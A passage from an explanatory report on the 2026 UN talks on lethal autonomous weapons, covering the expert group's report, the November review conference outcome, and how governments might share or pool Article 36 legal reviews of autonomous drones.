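Turkey added that nothing in the report should require anyone to share proprietary technology, source code or training data. This understanding does not bind other states, but it is consistent with the text, an earlier version of which encouraged only a voluntary exchange of practices. The text would therefore not help a Dutch reviewer obtain Fury's failure records.

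The chair also recorded how the group understood its description of an autonomous weapon, and two of his points affect systems that the Pentagon might classify differently. The description depends on what a system can do, regardless of its intended purpose. An aircraft that can attack without a person's approval would therefore seem to count even if its owner always keeps the approval step on. For a switchable version of Fury, this test would be simpler than asking which setting a particular air force uses.

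He also distinguished between a "specific group of targets" that military personnel have chosen, such as a particular formation, and a class of targets from which the system selects. A swarm sent after one identified group of tanks might fall outside the description, while a swarm told to attack any tank in a valley would fall within it. The distinction is reasonable in principle, but harder to apply if the tanks scatter and others arrive before the swarm does.

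The group adopted its report by consensus later on 4 September. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) argued that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) expressed more doubt about how much the delegations agreed in its subtitle, "Consensus Without Agreement?"

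### Who wants a treaty, and what the November conference decided

Support for using the text as a basis for negotiations had grown from 42 states in September 2025 to more than 70 a year later, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). At the CCW's review conference in November 2026, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one. Jurist reports that Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led this side. They argued that governments had not written the existing laws of war with automated targeting decisions in mind.

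Austria had made a more practical argument in September, at the preparatory meeting recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It warned that a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations" could undermine the law. Partners in a joint programme have this difficulty because engineers may have to satisfy several national readings of the same rule.

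The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and the American delegation preferred voluntary norms. Russia argued in September that humanitarian law already applies in full, that autonomous weapons could reduce harm, and that each state should choose its own form of human control. Turkey did not want the experts' work to become a step towards a treaty. Britain and China made statements welcoming the September report and supporting further talks, but neither asked for binding rules in them.

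The conference ended after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) describes hours of argument over a handful of words and says formal meetings were cancelled because of Russian procedural objections. The members gave the experts a two-year mandate to draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028. They will decide after that whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (Stanciuc, 2026) blames Russia for the failure to start formal treaty negotiations.

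The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called the result a significant achievement, while the ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate. Both reactions are understandable, because the new mandate is more specific than the last in requiring the experts to draft an instrument, but the same states can still refuse to make it binding in 2028.

Some observers and former military officials suggest moving the talks outside the CCW. Supporters of the ban on cluster munitions did this in 2008, which let them write a strict treaty without the agreement of every military power. Britain joined that treaty and the United States did not, so partners in joint weapons programmes had different obligations. An autonomous-weapons treaty made this way could bind Belgium but not its American supplier, which would give their lawyers another legal difference to manage.

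Even a binding protocol would help reviewers only if its measures on reviews and testing were mandatory. In *Box IV* (2026), a March statement to the experts, Stop Killer Robots asked them to delete the words "in addition to their legal obligations" from the section on those measures. It was concerned that this wording separated the measures from what the law requires.

### Sharing methods without sharing secrets

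Governments can improve their reviews without waiting for 2028. Australia convened expert meetings on reviewing autonomous weapons and reported on them to the Geneva talks in 2024, in a working paper listed in Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*. The resulting good practices are voluntary and mainly help states that have no established review procedure, which could be most of the parties to the Protocol. Such a state could learn when to involve lawyers, which engineers to consult and what test evidence to request, without being told anything secret about an Australian weapon.

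Good practices do not give reviewers the evidence they need, though. A small country may know to ask for a model's failure records but be too minor a customer to get them. Partners could also follow the same procedure and still reach different conclusions.

Governments would learn more from comparing their reviews of an invented weapon than from comparing their procedures. During the August and September session, the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, ran four workshops with realistic scenarios and questions about humanitarian law, according to UNODA, the UN disarmament office. Governments about to start a joint programme could go further by giving their reviewers the same fictional drone and test results and asking each for a written decision. If Italy rejected a 2 per cent error rate that Britain accepted, the partners would find out before signing a contract and without disclosing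 a real capability.

The declaration from the February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, was similarly cautious. It encouraged robust testing and, where security allows, sharing information about national oversight. Only 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed it, and the United States and China were not among them.

Applying these ideas during procurement may be more effective. In March, SIPRI and Canada's defence department presented research on this at the Geneva talks. During procurement, governments specify the human role, conduct legal reviews and check that a system works. They also have the most bargaining power over test data at this stage.

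### Could a joint body carry out the reviews?

NATO or a group of neighbouring countries could pool their specialists in a single office. There would be no legal obstacle to the office gathering evidence, but if it decided whether a weapon was lawful, each member would still have to make its own determination under Article 36. A government could probably adopt the office's opinion as its own, but only after checking that the opinion covered that government's treaties and intended use of the weapon.

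Sharing the evidence work could greatly reduce the total effort. Suppose ten countries buy the same drone, and a full review takes 12 person-months, with eight spent gathering and testing evidence and four on legal analysis. Ten separate reviews would take 120 person-months. If one office did the evidence work once and each country did its own legal analysis, the total would be 48 person-months, or 60 per cent less.

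Secrecy quickly reduces this saving. If the office can share only half of the evidence work, it spends four person-months on that half, and each country spends another four on the rest and four on the law. The total is 84 person-months, and the saving falls to 30 per cent. The parts that countries could not share would often be the most valuable, such as sensor recordings that show how a model behaves against a real enemy's equipment. Smaller members, which have the fewest specialists, would then have to repeat the hardest work themselves.

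Pooling the tests also removes the safeguard of having several teams check independently. If three national teams worked independently and each had an 80 per cent chance of finding a serious flaw, all three would miss it less than 1 per cent of the time. One joint team with the same ability would miss it 20 per cent of the time. The real difference would be smaller, since national teams often rely on the same supplier's data and a joint team could afford better equipment. Members would still be wise to keep some of their own tests, particularly for local terrain and civilian vehicles.

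Different treaty duties cause trouble even among close neighbours. Denmark, Norway and Sweden have joined the conventions that ban cluster munitions and anti-personnel mines. Finland never joined the cluster munitions convention and left the mine convention in January 2026. A Nordic office could test a minelaying drone once for all four countries, but it would have to write Finland a separate legal opinion. The problem is wider in NATO, because the United States and Turkey have no Article 36 duty and might resist paying for reviews they do not consider compulsory.

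The EU may be a more promising place to start. All its members have the Article 36 duty, and it can attach conditions to its funding. The Commission could require consortia funded by the European Defence Fund to give their test results and known failures to a joint technical office, which would pass them to national reviewers. The fund's rules are already meant to keep project results free from control by outside countries, so ITAR should be less of an obstacle than it is with an American drone. Firms would probably object that rivals might see their data, so the office would need strict rules on who could open each file. The grant agreement would also have to cover updates made after the project ends, so that the office's evidence applied to the version in service.
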